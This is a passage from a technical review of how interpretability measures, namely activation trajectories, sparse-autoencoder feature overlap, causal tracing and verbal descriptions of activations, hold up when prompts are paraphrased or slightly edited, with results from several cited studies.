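Positions depend mostly on the language, while velocity and curvature depend more on the logic. Five other Qwen and Llama models show the same pattern, with curvature correlations of 0.46 to 0.58 for shared logic and at most 0.17 for a shared topic or language. But the effect on velocity is small. The velocities of two texts with the same logic have a cosine of 0.17, which is an angle of 80°, so they still point in very different directions.

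The texts that share logic also share phrasing. Both versions of the weather and finance argument open with two "if … then" sentences, state facts in steps 4 and 5, and draw conclusions from step 6 onwards. The paths may bend where the text moves from conditional sentences to facts, regardless of the logic. Shuffling the steps disrupts both the phrasing pattern and the argument, so it cannot show which of them explains the bends. Testing texts with the same sentence forms but invalid conclusions could.

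Changing the topic also changes the meaning, so these texts are not surface edits. Translation is closer to a surface edit, but the same-logic scores average over both topics and languages. A separate score for translations of the same text would be a better measure of stability.

### Judging correctness from displacements

Damirchi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether a candidate answer to a question is correct. It takes the displacement of every token at every layer and passes them in order to an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence one item at a time. They also trained the same network on the raw activations, which tests whether the subtraction helps. The table gives the average accuracy on benchmarks that the classifier had not seen, using Llama 3.1 8B:

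| Training data | Linear probe | Raw activations | Displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 70.5% | 83.6% | 79.3% |
| ARC-Easy | 71.0% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 65.1% | 69.9% | 76.8% |

Taking displacements improved results by 7 points with one training set, worsened them by 4 points with another, and made almost no difference with the third. Damirchi and colleagues attribute the gain on OpenBookQA to the dataset's format, which puts a factual statement before the question and may encourage a classifier on raw activations to learn irrelevant details.

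They also trained toxicity classifiers and tested them on ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech. Displacements did better than raw activations on three of four models, by 0.4 to 2.2 points, and 1.2 points worse on the fourth. On more familiar toxicity data, raw activations did better in every case. If subtraction reliably removed details of wording, its advantage on new datasets should be more consistent.

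Much of the LSTM's improvement over the linear probe may come from using more of the model's activations, since the probe uses only one, from the middle layer. When the LSTM was given only the final token's displacements, its average on the unseen benchmarks fell from 79.3% to 73.7% after training on ARC-Challenge, but only from 76.3% to 76.1% after training on ARC-Easy.

Simple summaries of the trajectory did less well. Damirchi and colleagues tested displacement length, its changes between layers, total path length and curvature on four benchmarks with two models, and no single measure was consistently good at identifying correct answers. All these tests change both the questions and the format, and none compares a question with a paraphrase of it.

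### Cosine against distance

A path score can measure how far an activation moves or how much its direction changes. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) compared how well each measure predicts whether a model's answer is correct. They did not edit any prompts, so their results don't show whether either measure holds steady when the prompt changes slightly.

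Their score starts with the distance between the activations of neighbouring generated tokens at each layer. It then gives more weight to layers where the token's own activation moves furthest from one layer to the next, and averages over the response. They also tested the distance between tokens without the weights, and a version that replaces it with cosine similarity. These are the AUCs on GSM8K, the school math problems:

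| Model | Full score | Distance only | Cosine | Cosine, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

On GSM8K, the direction of the activations predicts correct answers from the Qwen3 models as well as distance does. Cosine similarity falls when two activations differ more, while distance rises, so reversing the sign of the cosine score makes the two comparable and turns an AUC of 0.16 into 0.84. Furuya and Tanimura conclude from the low cosine results before this reversal that the signal lies mainly in how far activations move.

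Distance keeps an advantage on harder tasks. On the competition problems of MATH-500, the reversed cosine reaches 0.64 to 0.67 on the Qwen3 models, compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for the full score. On science and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, the reversed cosine reaches 0.68 to 0.73 and the full score 0.77 to 0.80.

The exceptions are mostly models without special training in extended reasoning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, cosine similarity between neighbouring layers reached 0.77 on MATH-500 and 0.80 on GSM8K, compared with 0.54 and 0.59 for the full score. Here the sign did not need reversing. Without labelled answers, an operator would not know which sign to use for a new model.

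### Choosing layers, scales and tokens

One layer can dominate a path. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* (2026) measured the angle between each layer's input and output in several models, and found that it tends to be larger at the final layer than at the middle ones. Furuya and Tanimura's weighting may have a similar problem. Its temperature setting controls how much weight goes to the layer with the largest movement. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, the AUC is 0.7771 at every setting from near zero, where that layer gets all the weight, up to 10, so the score at the default of 1 probably depends on one layer per token. Researchers should report each layer's share of the total and repeat the calculation without the first and last layers.

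Activations that grow from layer to layer cause the same imbalance. If nine displacements have length 1 and the last has length 50, the last one supplies 85% of the path length. Dividing each displacement by the typical length for its layer, measured on reference prompts, corrects this and preserves the cancellation. Scaling each activation to length 1 before subtracting breaks the cancellation. In the earlier example, adding (2, 0) at every layer left the second displacement at length 6. With this scaling, the same edit changes its length from 0.35 to 0.43.

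The readout position matters as much for a trajectory as for a single activation. If the user omits the question mark, the prompt ends on a different token, so a path read at the last token differs from its first point onward. Averaging over all the tokens reduces this effect but makes the result depend on prompt length. If the tokens' displacements each have length 10 and are at right angles to one another, their average has length 5 for four tokens and 2.5 for 16. Changing "cat" to "a cat" also gives the new word half the weight in the average.

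Layers are easy to match between two versions of a prompt, because the model has the same number each time. Tokens are harder. The classifier by Damirchi and colleagues takes 32 displacements per token from Llama 3.1 8B, so a typo that adds one token to a 16-token prompt lengthens the sequence from 512 to 544. There are several ways to align the two versions:

| Method | Suitable for | Weakness |
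|---|---|---|
| Match the unchanged tokens by their place in the text | Typos, punctuation and spacing | Leaves out the edited word |
| Match whole sentences or steps, averaging within each | Rewording that keeps the order of steps | Hides changes within a step |
| Stretch both paths to the same length | Long generated answers | Can pair unrelated words in a short prompt |

Zhou and colleagues used steps, which works when two texts have the same logic but not when one has 8 steps and the other has 16. Furuya and Tanimura stretched responses to a common length to plot them together.

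### Comparisons on the same edits

No study here tests cosine similarity, a subspace method and layer displacements on the same surface edits. Liu and colleagues compared FlowLens with raw cosine on deleted question marks but did not report displacements or turning angles. Pandey and colleagues had both wording pairs and path measures but published only averages by family. Nor has anyone checked whether principal angles are smaller between subspaces fitted to displacements than between subspaces fitted to activations.

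A researcher could fill the gap by matching the 450 XSTest questions to their versions without question marks, using the angle between displacements as well as cosine similarity and FlowLens's coordinates. Taking the readings at both the last token of the text and the chat template's end-of-turn marker would help.

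## Sparse features, causal tracing and verbal descriptions

A small change in an activation can visibly change a sparse autoencoder's output, because each feature is either active or inactive. To measure how a prompt edit affects that output, a researcher has to compare lists of features instead of vectors.

### Comparing two lists of features

The usual measure is the Jaccard index. It divides the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

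J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a researcher takes the 20 strongest features for a prompt and the 20 strongest for its paraphrase, and the lists share 10. Together they contain 20 + 20 − 10 = 30 different features, so J is 10/30, or 0.33. Half of the original features are still on the list, although the index is only a third. For lists of 20, the conversion is:

| Features shared | 20 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
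|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 1 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0 |

Two random lists of 20 from an SAE with 16,384 features would share 0.02 features on average, so 0.33 is far above chance. A better baseline is the overlap between unrelated prompts, since some features are active on almost any text. The index also ignores rank within the list, so it counts a feature as kept if it falls from first to 20th place but as lost if it slips from 20th to 21st.

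### Paraphrases and the 20 strongest features

Ladner and Althoff used this index to test small models from five families. In each of 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, they read the features at the word with the most senses in WordNet, a choice that makes the test harder. They edited only the text before that word, because later words cannot affect its activation.

The mildest edit replaced one word with a WordNet synonym. A stronger one replaced every content word before the target, and in the strongest a language model rephrased the sentence but kept the target. They tested transcoders as well as SAEs. A transcoder also produces a short list of features, but it approximates the output of an MLP instead of rebuilding the activation. The table gives the Jaccard index for the top 20 features, averaged over layers:

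| Model | Tool | One synonym | All earlier content words | Full rephrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
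| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

For the Gemma 2 2B SAE, an index of 0.78 means that about 17 or 18 of the 20 features remain, and 0.54 means that about 14 do. For the GPT-2 SAE, only four or five remain after a full rephrase. The drops of 73% and 95% that Ladner and Althoff emphasise are for the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE, which has the lowest scores in the table.

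These figures come from searching a range of possible activations, not from comparing two real sentences. For each target word, Ladner and Althoff recorded the lowest and highest value that each coordinate of the activation took across the paraphrases. These ranges define a box, which an optimisation procedure searched for the point with the lowest overlap. If one paraphrase gives the coordinates (0, 1) and another gives (1, 0), the box also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), which neither paraphrase produced. With GPT-2's 768 coordinates, nearly all of the box consists of such combinations, so real paraphrases should usually keep more features than the table suggests.

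The pathogen example, in which a request's features change to ones about workplace culture, comes from the same kind of search. The request asks how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. Ladner and Althoff replaced "someone" with "somebody" and searched the resulting box for a point that suppressed the four biological features among the top eight. They found a point where all four were gone and only three of the original eight remained, a Jaccard index of 3/13, or 0.23. The example doesn't show that typing "somebody" has this effect. Even before the search, the top eight included features labelled as copyright and data structures, so an auditor would already have had a confusing list.

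Ladner and Althoff also cite earlier adversarial tests in which small, deliberately chosen changes to the input altered the features an SAE reported.

### How much of the change belongs to the model

Some of the lost features may reflect a real change in the model, since 21% of the one-synonym edits changed GPT-2's next-token prediction. But that figure comes from real sentences and the overlaps come from points found by search, so a reader can't use the 21% to correct the overlaps. It would help to know the overlap for real paraphrases, measured separately for those that changed the prediction and those that didn't.

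The differences between tools suggest that the scores depend on more than the model. After one word is replaced with a synonym, the GPT-2 SAE scores 0.37 and the GPT-2 transcoder 0.79. In Gemma 2 2B, the SAE scores higher than the transcoder. SAEs and transcoders approximate different quantities, so their scores need not match, but two researchers who each used a different one could reach very different conclusions about the same model.

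Ladner and Althoff then retrained the SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 to be accurate throughout the box instead of only on clean text. Their best method lowered the proven upper bound on the SAE's reconstruction error by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74.4 to 13.9.

The features themselves did not become much more stable. Ladner and Althoff could guarantee for only two or three of the top 20 features that they would stay in the top 20 throughout the box, a Jaccard index of 0.05 to 0.08. They attribute this to the model's own fragility, but the guarantee is also very conservative. It compares each feature's lowest possible strength with the highest possible strength of every other feature, even if the two extremes occur at different points in the box. And when an SAE has about 14 active features, its top 20 must include some inactive ones.

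Whether retraining improves accuracy also depends on the size of the disturbance. Retraining lowered the median error limit from 320 to 95 when each coordinate could move by up to 0.1, but raised it from 11 to 30 when each could move by only 0.01. A developer who mainly expects very small changes could end up with a less accurate SAE by retraining.

### Whether a particular feature stays active

An analyst who relies on one feature, for example as a warning sign, needs to know how often that feature disappears. Claire Tian, Katherine Tian and Nathan Hu proposed a measure for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), which asks whether a feature stays active on text similar in meaning to the text that activated it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, apply the idea to paraphrases:

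sensitivity = average, over texts that activate the feature, of the share of paraphrases that also activate it

If a feature is active on two texts, its sensitivity is the average fraction of each text's paraphrases on which it is also active. For example, if it is active on four of five paraphrases of the first text and two of five paraphrases of the second, its sensitivity is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6.

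They studied TopK SAEs, which score every feature, keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features score 0.90, 0.51 and 0.50. If a paraphrase changes the scores to 0.90, 0.50 and 0.52, the third feature replaces the second in the active set. The scores hardly change, but the Jaccard index between the two active sets is only 1/3.

The main experiments used layer 8 of GPT-2. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the team reviewed them by hand. They averaged the activations over up to 64 tokens of each text, which removed the need to match tokens between versions. They counted a feature as rare if it was active on 0.5% to 5% of a separate sample of activations, and as common if it was active on at least half.

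Rare features had a sensitivity of 0.650 with 3,072 features and a k of 32, but only 0.585 with 12,288 features and a k of 128. The sensitivity of common features fell less, from 0.998 to 0.956. Common features score high partly because they are active so often. A feature that is active on 90% of all texts would score about 0.9 even if the paraphrases were replaced with unrelated sentences.

To find out whether the number of features or the value of k was responsible, Huang and colleagues varied them separately:

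| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Number of features (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

The entries are the average sensitivity of rare features. A higher k makes rare features less stable, while the number of features makes almost no difference. A higher k also lets the SAE reconstruct activations more accurately, so a developer who picks the most accurate SAE may get the least stable rare features.

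The cutoff explains much of this. Huang and colleagues sorted features into eight equal groups by how far their scores were above the cutoff on the original text. After a paraphrase, 94.1% of the features in the group closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the group furthest from it. An analyst can therefore check a feature's margin above the cutoff before relying on it, without writing any paraphrases. This check works best within one SAE. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 74% of texts had a gap of less than 0.01 between the last score kept and the first one rejected, compared with 54% in GPT-2. Qwen's rare features still had a sensitivity of 0.929.

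To fix this, the team added a term to the SAE's training objective that penalises it when a feature active on a text fails to outrank its closest competitors on the paraphrase. On 1,712 pairs not used to choose the method, the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of accuracy. Sensitivity rose less in Qwen, from 0.929 to 0.946, and fell slightly in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.647 to 0.639.

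However, the repaired GPT-2 SAE was hardly better at distinguishing true paraphrases from mismatched ones. It kept 75.5% of its active features on the true paraphrase, up from 69.0%, but the gap between true and mismatched paraphrases only grew from 23.8 to 24.8 percentage points. The share kept on mismatched text must therefore have risen too, from about 45% to 51%. Most of the added stability came from features that stay active whether or not the meaning is the same.

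The averaging may also limit how far these results apply. The SAEs were trained on single-token activations, and an average over a whole text is a different kind of input. A feature read at one token could be more or less stable than one read from an average.

### When a word is added

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether a noun's features stay in place when adjectives are added. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow" should add features for the colour without removing those for the shovel. They put 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …", added up to five adjectives before each noun, and compared the features active at the noun.

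Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original features disappeared. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. The patterns were broadly similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In the smallest, Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the features lost in the middle layers had been active at an earlier layer. Most of these had fallen to near zero at the noun instead of becoming strongly negative. The model may therefore have already used some of the missing information.

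Adding an adjective adds meaning, so this experiment does not test surface edits, and Bolik and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to paraphrases. Some of the loss may be correct, because the word before the noun changes from "a" to "yellow", and a feature that responds to words after an article should then switch off. But the experiment shows that a missing feature is weak evidence that a concept is missing from the prompt. A TopK SAE cannot fully meet the expectation, because when all k places are taken, a new feature can only enter if an old one leaves.

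The same team also tested whether feature overlap captures differences in meaning. They used the Jaccard index to group words such as "hawk" and "penguin" into categories, and compared the groups with human ones. Although an SAE's labels are easier to read than a list of coordinates, feature overlap did no better than cosine similarity between the activations. Its rankings of how typical each word was of its category had almost no correlation with human rankings.

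### Copying activations between two wordings

Causal tracing has a further problem with reworded prompts. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, both runs use the same tokens, so it is obvious where to insert each saved activation. When the wording differs, the researcher has to decide which tokens correspond.

If each word is one token, the fifth token is "sofa" in "Can I buy a sofa today?" but "a" in "Can I please buy a sofa today?" A script that copies activations by position from the first prompt to the second would replace the activation for "a" with the one for "sofa". Any effect on the answer would then come partly from this mismatch.

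Matching each word with its counterpart solves only part of the problem, because an activation also contains information from earlier tokens. Suppose the original prompt contains "5 apples" and the new wording puts the number after "apples". Copying the original activation for "apples" can bring in the number before it appears in the new prompt. This early information may help the model answer correctly even if the replaced activation did not cause the error.

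One way to avoid the problem is to copy only the activation at the last token, since the chat template or the end of the instructions can make that token the same in every version. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) did this in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* when their wordings differed in length.

Two Gemma 3 and two Qwen3 models rated how strongly they agreed with 239 policy statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. Four kinds of rewrite kept a statement's meaning, for example by changing an active sentence to a passive one or "request" to "make a request", and two others reversed it. The wording affected Gemma 3 4B's own answers. Rewrites that kept the meaning typically moved its average answer by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for random sampling and 2.1 to 2.3 for switching to a different statement.

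To find where the change arose, they copied last-token activations from the run on the original statement into the run on the rewritten one. They measured how much of the difference between the two sets of answer probabilities this removed:

restoration = 1 − (difference after copying / difference before copying)

If copying reduces the difference from 0.8 to 0.2, the restoration is 0.75. A score of 1 means copying fully restored the original answer, and a negative score means it made the difference larger.

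Copying the full output of a middle or late layer gave the highest scores, partly because of how the method works. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token using only the residual stream at the final token, so copying it there restores the original answer for any two prompts, even unrelated ones. The layer at which the score starts to rise is therefore more informative than the high scores in late layers. Huang, Padó and Weeber recognise that the method finds places where copying is sufficient, and that the effect of the wording may begin elsewhere.

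They also found similar patterns for rewrites that kept the meaning and rewrites that reversed it, and suggested that both work through a shared mechanism. But the built-in rise towards the last layer would make the patterns look alike even without one. The evidence for rewrites that kept the meaning also comes only from the two smaller models, because the larger ones changed sides too rarely on these rewrites to give a reliable average.

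### Reordered math problems

Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reordering*, also copied activations at other tokens. They used the GSM8K math problems in Hindi and Malayalam, two languages in which speakers can often move phrases around without changing who did what. They reordered groups of closely connected words within each sentence, keeping each group together. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave no worked examples, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 61.8% in Hindi and from 76.9% to 61.9% in Malayalam. The other five models also did worse.

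For the tracing, they picked 65 Hindi and 67 Malayalam problems that Gemma solved in the original order but not in the new one. They divided the words into nine categories, such as numbers, verbs and punctuation, and copied the original activations for one category at a time. Copying was most effective per token in the intermediate layers, roughly 5 to 25. Copying the activations for an entity and its quantity together, such as a person and a number of apples, restored the correct answer most often. This fits the team's finding that the most common error was linking a quantity to the wrong entity.

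The comparison between categories is less certain than the one between layers. Nhayakkat and colleagues adjusted the layer results for the number of tokens copied, but a category's restoration rate is just the share of problems repaired by copying its tokens. Copying a category with more tokens transfers more of the original run, which gives it a better chance of restoring the answer. All the chosen problems were also ones where the model had switched from right to wrong, and some may have been so borderline that almost any disturbance would switch them back. Copying the same number of activations from an unrelated problem would show how often that happens.

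### A result that held across templates

Both of these studies use tracing to explain why an answer changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) addresses a separate question and reports that its own tracing results stayed the same under new wording.

The researchers gave ten models from five families short descriptions of personal events and asked them to choose the writer's emotion from 13 options. Linear probes on the last token's activation improved until around the middle layers and then levelled off. The researchers also copied last-token activations from the run on one description into the run on another with a different emotion, five neighbouring layers at a time. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, copying the residual stream had no effect in the early layers, but from about layer 10 onward it usually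 transferred the emotion.

The method again guarantees success in the late layers, but the researchers also copied the outputs of attention and of the MLPs separately. These outputs transferred the emotion only in a few middle layers, such as layers 9 to 11 for attention in Llama 3.2 1B, a result the method doesn't guarantee. In a control task about syntax, the final layers mattered most, so the middle layers don't matter most for every task.

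Tak and colleagues report that changing the prompt's wording, format, structure or number of worked examples did not affect these findings. This doesn't conflict with the other two studies, because the stable result is a pattern across layers, averaged over thousands of descriptions, and individual readings could still have changed. Tak and colleagues also used only descriptions for which the model chose the same emotion as the writer, at least 2,700 per model. This leaves out many of the borderline cases in which a new wording is most likely to change the answer. They ran some of the robustness tests only on Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the ten models, so it's less clear how far the result extends to the larger ones.

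### Two prompts in a verbal description

Verbal descriptions involve two prompts that a researcher can reword. One is the prompt under study, which produces the activation. The other is the question put to the describer, the language model that turns the activation into words.

Rewording the question doesn't change the activation, so any change in the description comes from the describer. In a 2025 test, rewording changed accuracy by up to 60% on one task, but by far less on average. A describer can therefore look reliable across a set of tasks and still be a poor choice for one of them. Researchers should try several wordings of the question on their own task before choosing one.

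Rewording the prompt under study can change the activation as well as the description. If the description changes, the cause may be the describer, the readout position or the model's own computation. The researcher can separate the effect of the question from the effect of the edit by testing every combination. Suppose a describer has to name the item a customer wants to buy, and gets these shares right:

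| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 82% | 50% |
| Prompts with a typo | 79% | 47% |

The typo lowers the score by three percentage points with either question, while switching from question A to question B lowers it by 32. If the researcher used question A for the original prompts and question B for the misspelt ones, the typo would appear to lower the score by 35 points.

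The describer may also guess the answer from the question. If asked which piece of furniture the customer wants, it may say "a sofa" without using the activation, and its answers would then be very stable under typos. To test whether the describer is guessing from the question, the researcher can insert the activation from an unrelated prompt and check whether the answer is still "a sofa".

A correct description may hide a change in the activation. As the describer processes the inserted activation through its own layers, it may correct a spelling error that the original model had only partly repaired. It could then return "sofa" for both "sofa" and "sfoa", although their activations are far apart. A linear probe could score those activations differently, so a stable description does not show that other methods will be stable on the same prompts.
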